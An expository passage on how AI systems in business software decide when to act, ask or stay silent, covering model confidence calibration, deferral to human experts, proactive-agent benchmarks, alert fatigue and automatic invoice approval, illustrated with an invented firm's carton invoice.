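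Language models tend to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age. On average they stated 34.2% confidence that the guess was within a year of the truth, but the true probability was 9.6%. An accounting program with the same tendency would send the clerk routine bills it could have approved and would approve too many of the puzzling ones.

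Some newer models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and gave a probability for every answer. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Choosing among the four options at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the one human volunteer, but five models did worse than that random baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. A firm that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that its old threshold still fits.

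The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these figures don't measure calibration alone. The invented firm would need to know whether answers the model gives with 99.6% confidence are right 99.6% of the time, and 200 questions are far too few to show that.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the models it tested stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time. Some answers contained no confidence figure that a program could read. Accounting software needs a fixed response to such answers, and the safe one is to treat the invoice as below the confidence threshold.

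A model may already contain the information needed to state its confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced the error considerably. This adjustment requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies selling a model over the internet often don't give.

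A firm without that access can still correct the scores from outcomes. If invoices scored at 0.997 turn out to be in order 98% of the time, the software can treat 0.997 as 0.98. The firm has to check a sample of approved invoices to find this out. The software must then use the corrected score when it decides whether to act, ask or stay silent. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can do well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes its behaviour.

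### Handing over the cases a person handles better

Engineers had a version of the threshold rule long before LookOut. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an item, an ability researchers now call the reject option. The system declines when the expected loss from answering exceeds the fixed loss from declining. If an error carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. If a review costs £4 and an error costs £1,000, c is 0.004 and the threshold is again 0.996.

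*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, software that assigns account codes could use a higher threshold for travel than for packaging if it tends to overestimate the probability of travel.

A fixed cost of declining also ignores who gets the case next and how well they will handle it. Learning to defer includes that person in the training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model that can either predict an answer or hand the case to an expert. If all errors cost the same and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to hand over whenever

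P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(model is right | case)

If each case goes to whoever is more likely to judge it correctly, the software may hand over the cases where it is more confident. Suppose accounting software judges price differences correctly 97% of the time and the clerk 99%, while for duplicate invoices the figures are 90% and 70%. The software should pass the price differences to the clerk and handle the duplicates itself, but a single confidence threshold would make it do the opposite.

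Mozannar and Sontag add "hand over" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the model for favouring the correct answer, and also for favouring "hand over", but only on cases the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag show how the simpler method of training the model alone, estimating the expert's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail. A simple model trained alone is fitted to every kind of case, including those the expert already handles perfectly, and may end up good at none of them. If training takes the expert's performance into account, the model can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly.

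The method needs cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one. For most past invoices, the invented firm has only the clerk's decision. If it treated those decisions as correct, the clerks would be right every time by definition, and the software would learn to hand every invoice to them. So the firm would first have to audit a sample of past invoices.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A similar drop in an accounts office would mean more false holds. The paper's own system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and hands over fewer cases when it falls. It beat ordinary learning to defer on image, X-ray and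 hate-speech tasks, though with simulated experts. However, it can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over.

### Guessed costs, other people's losses and rare disasters

Nobody at the invented firm has measured the £1,000 cost of a false approval. If the true figure is £500, the threshold should be 0.992, which allows twice the chance of error. Setting the threshold directly doesn't avoid the problem because, as Horvitz notes, any threshold implies some set of utilities. A manager who picks 0.99, with a £4 review and a clerk who makes no mistakes, is implicitly assuming that a false approval costs £400. Calculating that figure helps her check her choice.

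In the permission study by Wu and colleagues, 92.8% of the combined system's grants were ones users wanted, or about 13 right grants for every wrong one. Granting all these requests was worthwhile only if a wrong grant did less than 13 times as much harm as a right one did good. That ratio can be easier to judge than the amount of harm or good. If a right grant saves a few seconds on a prompt and a wrong one discloses a social security number to the wrong party, the harm is clearly more than 13 times the good.

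When the cost of leaving an invoice to a clerk is hard to state, the firm can set a target instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) study two kinds of target in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. The firm can fix the highest error rate it will accept among automatic approvals and approve as many invoices as that allows. Or it can fix the share of invoices to approve automatically, say 95% because clerks have time for the rest, and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and his colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's cost model, a cut-off on expected loss. With a fixed share, the software only has to rank invoices correctly by risk, so its scores need not be true probabilities. But it would still approve 95% of all invoices if many more of them were bad.

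Horvitz defines value as value for the user, which makes other people's losses harder to include. The £4 cost of a review leaves out the supplier's loss from waiting for payment while a good invoice sits in the queue. If the wait costs the supplier £30, counting it lowers p* from 0.996 to 0.967. The calculation is easy, but the firm has little reason to include a cost that somebody else bears.

Using the average loss gives the wrong threshold when a few losses are very large. Suppose that of 100 false approvals, 99 cost £100 each and one costs £90,100. The average is £1,000, which gives a p* of 0.996. That is too high for the small losses, where p* should be 0.96, and too low for the large one, where it should be about 0.99996, or one error in some 22,500 approvals. A firm that receives a dozen such large invoices a year could never check whether its software was that reliable. The £4,820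 invoice has the same problem on a smaller scale, since p* is 0.967 if the supplier has overcharged by £120 and 0.999 if the whole invoice is a forgery.

The usual safeguard is a cap on the amount the software can approve. For example, a firm might let it approve invoices up to £10,000 and send anything larger to a person, whatever its score. People then have to review some invoices that the software would have approved correctly, but the cap limits the loss from any one invoice the software approves and makes the average loss on invoices under the cap more useful.

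### When an agent takes many steps

An agent paying this month's invoices may take twenty steps, so Horvitz's rule has no single p to use. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the task succeeds only 82% of the time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, argues that calibration methods designed for single answers don't fit agents, because errors compound and outside tools add uncertainty. It is also often unclear which steps are right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that a long task usually has many good routes, so only the final outcome shows whether the agent succeeded.

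Agents have been poor at estimating their final success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had each model review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
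| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling the original estimates worked better, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't make the estimates better at distinguishing successful work from failed work. A successful piece of work had only a 58% chance of getting a higher estimate than a failed one, compared with 50% by chance. The rescaled estimates would be accurate on average but of little use for deciding which work to accept.

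Training can help with part of this. Hathidara trained a small model to estimate, at every step, its chance of finishing a task in a text-based game. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its estimates showed from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. They were still poor at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An accounting agent trained this way might give low scores to invoices from a difficult supplier but fail to lower its score when it was mishandling an easy invoice.

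A firm can treat irreversible steps separately. The agent may search records, compare figures and draft messages freely, because a clerk can discard the results, but it must stop for a check before it releases a payment or sends a message to a supplier. The question is then narrower, such as whether a payment is due, so the firm can collect outcomes for it and set a threshold. Choosing which steps to check takes some thought, because a change that looks easy to undo may go unnoticed. If the agent changes a purchase order from £4,700 to £4,820 to match an invoice, nobody has a reason to look for the £120 difference.

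## How software chooses what to point out and when

Suppose the £4,820 invoice was for 1,000 cartons and the invented firm's software approved it. A month later the supplier bills £4,950 for another 1,000 cartons, and a month after that £5,080. The buyer copies the latest price onto each new order, so every invoice is less than 3% above its order and the software approves all three. The firm now pays £380 a month more than it first agreed, a rise of 8.1%, and no clerk has opened any of the invoices.

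Checking invoices one at a time won't reveal a trend, because each looks much like the last. The software has to compare several months of invoices and alert somebody to the trend without being asked. It does this at the suggest depth, where it changes nothing in the accounts, so a mistake wastes somebody's time but doesn't cause a wrong payment.

### From the records to the buyer's screen

The software monitors the records for departures from the usual pattern and for opportunities, such as discounts. It ranks each finding against the others, chooses when to show it, and presents it with reasons.

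The software first has to choose what to measure. A supplier's bills can rise because its prices went up or because the firm bought more, so the software should track the price per carton, which rose from £4.70 to £4.82, £4.95 and then £5.08. If the firm's records hold only invoice totals, the software can't tell a price rise from a bigger order.

A simple rule would flag any supplier whose price has risen three months in a row. Four different prices can come in 24 orders, only one of which rises every month. If prices merely varied at random around a fixed level, the rule would flag one supplier in 24. With 600 suppliers billing monthly, that is 25 false alarms a month. If two suppliers really are raising their prices, only 2 of the 27 flags are worth reading. Requiring a total rise of at least 5% might remove 22 of the false alarms and keep both real cases, but a supplier who adds 1.5%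 a month would go unflagged.

The software then has to rank the carton price against whatever else it has found. On an invented Tuesday, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Chance it is right | Value if right | Expected value | When the value is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carton price up 8.1% without agreement | 40% | £2,280 a year, if the supplier takes back half the rise | £912 | From the next order, in three weeks |
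| Duplicate of a £900 invoice | 90% | £900 | £810 | When Friday's payments go out |
| Discount for paying today | 100% | £60 | £60 | Tonight |

Ranking the findings by expected value puts the cartons first and the discount last, and ranking them by urgency reverses the order. A program that showed only the most valuable finding each morning would miss the discount, and one that always showed the most urgent would fill the list with small sums. The software does better to estimate what the firm would lose by waiting for a more convenient moment to show each finding. The discount can't wait, the duplicate can wait until Thursday, and the carton price is most useful when the buyer is about to write the next order.

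Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* describes a similar choice for programming agents. The agent can notify the programmer, ask a question, prepare a draft or stay silent, and it weighs how disruptive each option would be against its expected benefit, much as Horvitz's rule does. Google Labs treats silence as an explicit decision and proposes to score it like the others. At the invented firm, this would mean listing the findings the software held back and having somebody review the list once a month, because otherwise nobody would learn about a good finding that was wrongly held back.

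The last step is wording the message. "Unusual supplier activity" would force the buyer to repeat the software's search. A useful message includes the four prices, links to the four invoices, the date the next order is due, and a note that the firm has no record of agreeing to an increase. The buyer can check all of that in a minute. Google Labs also proposes to measure whether an insight is based on real evidence and represents it accurately. Even if the four prices were correct, an accusation of overcharging would go too far, since the price of cardboard may have risen for everyone.

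### Finding a problem that nobody has mentioned

A programmer can write the carton rule in a few lines because it uses numbers stored in known places. But much of what an office worker would like to know is in e-mails, calendars and documents, where the software needs a language model to find it.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with PROBE, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases. Each case contains about 80 e-mails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an imaginary worker. They include evidence of a problem, such as missing documentation, and this evidence is often spread over several documents. The model must identify those documents, state the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that resolves it, along with details such as whom to write to.

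The best models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both scored 0.40 out of 1 on choosing the action. Partly correct answers earned half a mark, so neither model can have fully solved more than 40% of the cases. GPT-5 was the best at searching, but it found only 59% of the relevant documents, and 27% of the documents it picked were irrelevant. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

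The models above received all the documents at once. In PROBE, Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent frameworks that had to find documents with search tools, and the best scored 0.11. They think the search tools are the likely cause of the low scores. These results are more relevant to accounting software, since a firm with 100,000 invoices a year can't give them all to a model at once and its software has to search too.

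Three people who did the same task from short summaries, with the irrelevant documents removed, averaged 0.67 on choosing the action. The best action is evidently debatable in some cases even when the evidence is easy to find, so 1.0 isn't a realistic target. GPT-4.1 also wrote the documents, and real office files are likely to be messier.

Noticing what a user needs seems to be partly separate from general ability. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) tested 16 models in conversation. In the hardest part, the user says that a task is finished, and the model passes only if it adds something useful based on an earlier detail. For example, when a user is about to load a car with equipment for an event, a good reply suggests packing it in reverse order of installation, so that the things needed first come out first. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 37.2% of these cases, and 14 of the 16 models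 passed fewer than 20%. Kimi K2.6, which rivals GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests, passed 7.4%.

Some of this shortfall may come from habit. When the researchers showed a model the criteria for a good proactive reply, human raters preferred its new replies to its ordinary ones in 80% of comparisons, excluding ties. However, the raters were reading finished conversations, so the extra advice could not interrupt their own work.

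### What an alert costs

Ten minutes of a clerk's time costs the invented firm £4, so an alert that takes two minutes to read costs 80p. If it arrives while she is reconciling a bank statement, she also has to find her place again. A false alarm costs as much as a real one but has no benefit.

Each alert can also reduce the attention that later ones get. Suppose the software shows the finance manager its five best findings every day. Two are real and worth £500 each, and she deals properly with 90% of what she sees, so the firm gains £900 a day on average. The software then starts showing her 20 findings a day. Three are real, but she now deals properly with only 60% of what she sees. The firm still gains £900 (3 × 60% × £500), and the manager spends an extra half hour reading. None of the 15 extra alerts looks harmful on its own, since each takes two minutes to read and might be worth £500.

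Hospitals have the best measurements of this effect. Their prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as possible drug interactions, and doctors can accept or override each warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It argues that rates this high effectively cancel the safety benefit.

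The override rate alone doesn't support that conclusion. The same review describes a medical centre whose software issued an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 44 of the 48 might have been right every time. The harm depends on how many of the other four she also overrode. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that after enough false alarms, overriding becomes a habit and doctors dismiss true warnings too. The medical centre withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

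A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, links the problem to the number of alerts. It cites a study in British hospitals where nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode alerts more often, than nurses who received fewer than 10. This fits the idea that alerts use up attention, but some of the data was self-reported, and wards with more alerts may simply be busier.

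The review also lists possible remedies, including software that learns how each doctor responds to alerts and hides the ones that doctor would ignore. Hospitals have tried this only in single-site studies. The danger is that a tired doctor's careless overrides would teach the software to hide the warnings she most needs, just as careless approvals teach accounting software to approve bad invoices.

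More selective alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of them. The rate was 60% for patients who already had such a drug on their record and about 4% for everyone else, probably because a doctor can more easily change a new prescription than one the patient already seems to tolerate. Similarly, the invented firm's buyer can do more about the carton price before he places an order than after the cartons arrive.

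Some alerts are accurate but come at the wrong step. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminded doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. Pharmacists had to do their part of the check first, so a doctor who opened the record before they had finished got a reminder she could not yet act on.

### Choosing the moment

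Software has to infer from a person's activity when help would be welcome. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. The recordings contain 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involve an AI model. The software has to predict from the previous five minutes of activity whether the user is about to turn to an AI model and, if so, what for.

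The best model without extra training, DeepSeek V3.2, was right about the timing 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It caught 81% of the moments when users wanted help, but 39% of its interventions were unwanted. The test has roughly equal numbers of moments when users wanted help and moments when they didn't. If users wanted help at only a quarter of moments, as in the recordings, the same error rates would make about two-thirds of the interventions unwanted. That share should be somewhat lower in real use, because the researchers deliberately chose unwanted moments that resembled wanted ones.

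Training on real behaviour helped more than clever prompting. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of synthetic ones. One difference is that real people turn to AI in bursts separated by long gaps, while synthetic users spread their requests more evenly. The test treats opening a chatbot as a stand-in for being open to an unprompted suggestion. A student who opens a chatbot wants help, but might not have welcomed an assistant that spoke up a minute earlier.

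Oh and colleagues published a test called Proactivity-Gym in September 2026. Each of its ten scenarios lasts seven to ten simulated days and includes a simulated user who reacts to what the agent does. They tested 23 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions.

In one scenario, Jordan is buying a monitor and has 20 minutes free for a phone session. Reviewing the purchase takes ten minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20, so he can't do both. Orders close at noon, but he can add the warranty within the next 30 days. A good agent notices the difference in deadlines without a hint, brings up the purchase now, and puts the warranty off until Sunday, when he has time.

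Claude Opus 5 did best overall, with 65.1 out of 100 for useful work, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for matching the user's preferred intervention depth. No other model averaged 20% on timing. An agent got no credit if it dealt with the purchase but said nothing about the warranty. Across all combinations, the agents prioritized the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other one only 11% of the time, so the low scores reflect omitted tasks as well as wrong priorities.

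The harness also made a large difference to timing scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 41.1% in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each scenario contains only one such conflict, so these percentages come from repeated runs of ten situations and might change a good deal with a different ten. Still, they suggest that a firm should test the whole product it intends to use, since a model's score in one program may not carry over to another.

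| Test | Built by | Task | Data | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROBE | Pasternak and colleagues | Find a hidden problem and choose the remedy | 1,000 synthetic cases | 0.40 out of 1 |
| ProAgentBench | Tang and colleagues | Predict when a user wants AI help, and what for | 28,528 real events | 64.4% on timing, or 74.0% after training |
| Proactivity-Gym | Oh and colleagues | Help a simulated user for several days | 10 hand-written scenarios | 65.1 out of 100 for useful work, 51.7% on timing |

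### What people say they want

Oh and colleagues also asked their 30 participants when they would want help. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of responses, but accepted help that the agent prepared overnight in 97.8%, even if it needed correcting in the morning.

These figures are weaker evidence about interruption than they seem, because the immediate help in all three scenarios also competed for computing resources: a shared processor, a daily AI allowance or the user's laptop. In one scenario, the user needs 8 points of AI allowance to finish a job application and the agent's unrequested work would leave only 4, so almost anyone would refuse it. A separate question is a better guide to the value of attention, because the immediate help threatened neither resources nor deadlines and took only ten minutes to review. Even then, 64.4% preferred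 to have it done overnight. One participant who chose immediate help explained that he could then correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

As described earlier, participants' trust fell when an agent overstepped the user's chosen depth. It also fell when an agent kept asking about tasks the user had told it to handle alone, but participants were more forgiving of this. The researchers had them choose between incomplete work at the right depth and complete work at the wrong depth. The incomplete work was chosen by 68.3% when the user had asked to approve everything, but by only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. In the second case, most accepted an unnecessary question in exchange for complete work.

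All of these participants judged written scenarios, and none had to correct a bad draft. Most were students, and all knew language models well. Someone who says she would gladly spend 20 minutes on corrections may be less willing after a few days of making them.

Studies of programmers support the same conclusion about timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try different versions of an assistant. The programmers worked more efficiently when it offered help unasked than when it waited for a request. The unrequested help also disrupted them, but less so when the screen showed what the assistant was doing. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Nadine Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days. The developers took up about half of the suggestions that appeared just after they had saved a finished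 piece of work to the project, and dismissed most of those that appeared in the middle of a task. For a clerk, the equivalent time would be after she closes one invoice and before she opens the next.

### From the Office Assistant to the morning briefing

In the 1990s, Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research built Lumière, a prototype that monitored users for signs of difficulty, such as pauses and undone actions, and estimated what help they needed and whether offering it was worth the interruption. In early trials, human experts stood in for the software. When an expert guessed wrong, users sometimes tried the suggested feature anyway, which persuaded the expert that the guess had been right. The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Office 97, drew on this research but left out much of it. Simple rules triggered its unrequested tips, and it kept no lasting profile of what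 a user already knew, so it could offer help with letters to someone who had written hundreds. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

Recent consumer products have mostly delivered everything once a day instead of guessing when to interrupt. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, used a person's past chats and, if connected, calendar and e-mail to prepare a set of cards each morning. It showed only a handful, then ended with the message "That's all for today" (Urdiales Antelo, 2025, *ChatGPT Pulse Delivers Curated News and Insights to Help Professionals Stay Informed*). A fixed time and a short list demand little attention, but the ranking has to be good because items below the cutoff may never appear. A discount that arrives at ten in the morning and expires at midnight would also be too late for that morning's briefing and gone before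 the next.

*Dagelijkse Pulse-briefing van ChatGPT stopt binnen nu en twee weken*, a 2026 article on the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, reported that OpenAI was about to close ChatGPT's daily Pulse briefing, a little over half a year after its launch, and was pointing users to scheduled tasks instead. OpenAI gave no reason, but the site guessed that few people used or valued Pulse.

With a scheduled task, the user decides what the software should look for and when. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) add that, since August, Plus and Pro subscribers can also have a task start when they receive an e-mail or a message on the workplace chat service Slack, for instance to draft next steps after a client sends feedback. Any action that needs approval waits for the user. The software has less to guess than it did with Pulse, but it can find only what the user thought to ask about. A finance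 manager who has never suspected the carton supplier won't set up a task to watch its prices.

Google has moved towards software that takes more initiative. In December 2025 it began testing CC, an assistant that e-mails a daily briefing called "Your Day Ahead". Android Central's *I tried Google's CC productivity agent in Workspace* found that the briefing linked to its sources, suggested actions such as replying to a colleague, and reminded the reviewer of a meeting he had set weeks before. Google turned the briefing into a feature of its Gemini app in May 2026. In September, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced that CC itself would become an agent for households.

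The new version of CC, Google's AI agent for families and groups, has its own Google account, with which up to six family members can share e-mails and files. Lilly (2026) reports in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* that CC can fill in registration forms and plan a week's meals as well as send a morning briefing. It remains an early experiment for adults in the United States, with a waiting list for new users. According to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*, CC asks for permission before tasks such as completing forms. The briefing goes to every member, so six people may spend time reading a line about one child's football practice.

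## How automatic approval works in business software

Unlike an alert about carton prices, which doesn't change the accounts, an approval commits the firm to pay. Accounting software approves an invoice after a series of checks, many of which need no AI. At the fictional firm, the £4,820 invoice goes through eight steps between the supplier's e-mail and the bank.

| Step | Fixed rule | Learned from past records | Work for a language model or agent |
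| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the document | Supplier, amount and date must be present | Layouts of regular suppliers | Find the fields on a new layout |
| Match to order and delivery | Quantity and price must agree | Nothing | Find the order if the invoice quotes no number |
| Apply the tolerance | Up to 3% over the order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assign an account code | Default codes for some suppliers | Codes clerks chose for similar lines | Interpret an unfamiliar description |
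| Check for anomalies | No repeated invoice number | Usual amounts and frequency | Turn a manager's instructions into checks |
| Route | Spending limits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approve or hold | All checks passed | Confidence above the action threshold | Apply a written policy |
| Release the payment | Approved and due | Nothing | Put the batch together |

### Reading the invoice and finding the order

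When an invoice arrives as a PDF, character recognition turns the page into text, and the software then has to identify fields such as the total and the tax. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes an agent that uses language models to recognise most fields, even on layouts it has not processed before. Customers train it only on the few fields it misses, usually for suppliers who send many invoices.

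The software also has to identify the supplier. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent, which works inside the company's Business Central accounting software, can match a tax registration number exactly, compare names and addresses, or run an AI search of past transactions when exact matching fails. A name match is less certain than a registration number match because a similar name may belong to a different company.

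In a three-way match, the software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. The check is useful because the supplier, the buyer and the warehouse each provide one of the documents. For the £4,820 invoice, all three documents show 1,000 cartons. A two-way match leaves out the delivery record, so the firm could pay for cartons that never arrived.

The match can also fail when the delivery and price are correct. In one example from Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a supplier delivers two computers and bills the agreed price, but someone interrupts the warehouse worker before he records the delivery. The invoice line fails the match because that record is missing, and the supplier has to wait for payment.

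Some invoices don't quote an order number. In January 2026, Microsoft planned a public preview of a feature that uses AI to find the likely order. This saves a clerk the search, but a wrong guess can make the later checks unreliable. If the invented firm has another open order with the same supplier for £4,850 and the software picks it, the £4,820 invoice appears to be £30 under the agreed price.

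### What the tolerance lets through

Firms accept small differences between an invoice and its order because paying a clerk to check them costs money. For example, a £4,820 invoice for a £4,700 order is £120, or 2.6%, over. The invoice passes if the firm's tolerance is 3%, which allows up to £4,841, but the software holds it if the tolerance is 2%, which allows up to £4,794.

The result also depends on which figures the software compares. On the invoice for the two computers in Microsoft's example, the supplier also bills $41 each for two computer mice ordered at $40, which is 2.5% more. The line fails a 2% tolerance on the unit price but passes a 10% tolerance on the line total. In Microsoft's other example, the price of some machines rises slightly and the shipping charge goes from $3,000 to $4,000. The invoice still passes because the checks compare the price and quantity of the machines.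 If the invented supplier had listed its £120 as a separate delivery charge, the carton price would have matched exactly.

A percentage alone is a poor way to decide which invoices a clerk should review. Suppose a review costs £4 and always finds out whether the firm owes the extra money. An invoice 2.5% over a £1,000 order has an excess of £25, so a review pays for itself only if at least 16% of such excesses are unjustified (4/25). For a £120 excess, about 3% is enough (4/120). The firm should therefore allow a smaller percentage excess on large orders than on small ones.

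SAP's *Tolerances*, a help page for an older release, describes software that blocks payment if an invoice exceeds either a percentage limit or a cash limit. With limits of 3% and £100, the invented firm would hold the £4,820 invoice because it is over the cash limit, though within the percentage limit. It would also hold a £312 invoice against a £300 order, because the £12 difference is 4% of the order.

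The limits may also apply in only one direction. To prevent overpayment, SAP's current cloud product, S/4HANA Cloud Public Edition, blocks payment when the price is too far above the order but only issues a warning when it is too far below. If the software misreads £4,820 as £4,280, the invoice looks 8.9% too cheap and payment is not blocked, so the firm may underpay the supplier by £540.

A failed match doesn't always stop an invoice. Microsoft's system lets processing continue unless the firm has chosen to require approval for invoices with discrepancies. Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the software won't post an entry outside the tolerance until a purchasing manager corrects or overrides it.

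Even a tolerance that works as intended reduces the firm's control over spending somewhat. If the invented firm places £50 million of orders a year, a 3% tolerance lets suppliers bill up to £1.5 million more without anyone agreeing to it. Most suppliers won't come close to the limit, but the firm should know how much extra they billed within the tolerance.

### Assigning the code and looking for anomalies

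Microsoft's agent suggests account codes based on the description on each line, the firm's list of accounts and its past transactions. Microsoft warns that firms with little history will get fewer suggestions. Oracle's agent can fill in missing codes using rules a user has described in ordinary language, but it doesn't replace existing values.

A wrong code doesn't change the amount on an invoice, but it can send the invoice to the wrong person. Suppose the invented firm routes packaging invoices to the warehouse manager and travel invoices to the office manager. If the software codes the cartons as travel, the invoice goes to the office manager, who doesn't know what cartons should cost.

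The anomaly check looks for problems that matching misses, such as duplicate invoices or unusual amounts. Oracle supplies a set of checks, which users can adjust by typing instructions. When a check finds a problem, Oracle's agent holds the invoice until a user cancels it, corrects it or overrides the warning. The other invoices continue towards payment.

Here the language model helps write the check, but a fixed rule can then apply it to every invoice. The manager can read the rule and work out what it would do, but the rule will catch only the kinds of anomaly that somebody has defined.

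### Spending limits and the approval itself

Delegated spending limits set how much of the firm's money each employee may commit. At the invented firm, a clerk can approve invoices up to £5,000, a department manager up to £25,000, and only the finance director can approve more. The £4,820 invoice falls within the clerk's limit. Sage Intacct's *About bill approvals in Accounts Payable* describes routing bills for approval by supplier and department as well as by amount.

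The firm has to decide whether to give the software its own approval limit. If the software uses the clerk's £5,000 limit, it can approve two invoices for £4,820 each, even though a single invoice for £9,640 would have gone to a manager. A clerk who received both on the same morning might notice that somebody had split one purchase into two, but the software will detect this only if one of its checks adds up a supplier's recent invoices.

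Braintree, a Microsoft partner that sells advice on setting up these agents, says agent-prepared invoices above a separate threshold should need a second approval, whatever the agent recommends. Its *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) also suggests leaving new suppliers, tax questions and dealings with related parties to people. The last category would cover bills from companies connected to a director, all of which the invented finance manager wants to see.

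Approvals can be automatic without any AI. Sage Intacct's *Troubleshoot bill approvals* lists several cases in which the software records an approval by itself, including when a bill is below the minimum amount for review, or when a policy routes bills by supplier and the supplier's record names no approver. In the second case, somebody may have left the approver field empty by mistake.

A language model can handle more of the decision by applying a written policy to each request. ServiceNow's *Explore intelligent approvals* describes software that reads a company's policy documents and returns one of three results: approve, reject or can't decide. It sends requests it can't decide to a person. ServiceNow says this saves programmers from having to translate policies into code.

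Suppose the invented firm's policy allows "reasonable delivery charges". Software that turns the policy into a rule might set a limit of £150, which the manager could see and change. A model that applies the policy directly would judge whether the charge on each invoice was reasonable. It might correctly accept a £300 charge for delivery to a remote island, which the rule would stop. But the manager couldn't list in advance what the model would accept, and would have to test it on many past invoices to get a rough idea.

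An executive at the invoice software company Tungsten Automation told the payments news site PYMNTS that she expects agents to take over work now done by rigid rules, provided people can trace what the agents did. A person would still handle large amounts and unusual locations. Keeping spending limits as fixed rules still makes sense in that case, because software can check whether £4,820 is less than £5,000 without a language model.

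The last step is releasing the payment. At the invented firm, a manager does this once a week for about 2,000 invoices. The software can confirm that each line in the batch belongs to an approved invoice and that the money will go to the bank account on file, but it can't use the batch to check whether the approvals were right.

### Keeping the duties apart

Accountants divide this work between people under a principle called segregation of duties. No single identity may create a transaction, approve it and pay it. At the fictional firm, a clerk who makes up a supplier still needs someone else to approve the supplier's invoice and a manager to release the money. A second person may also catch honest mistakes that the first one missed.

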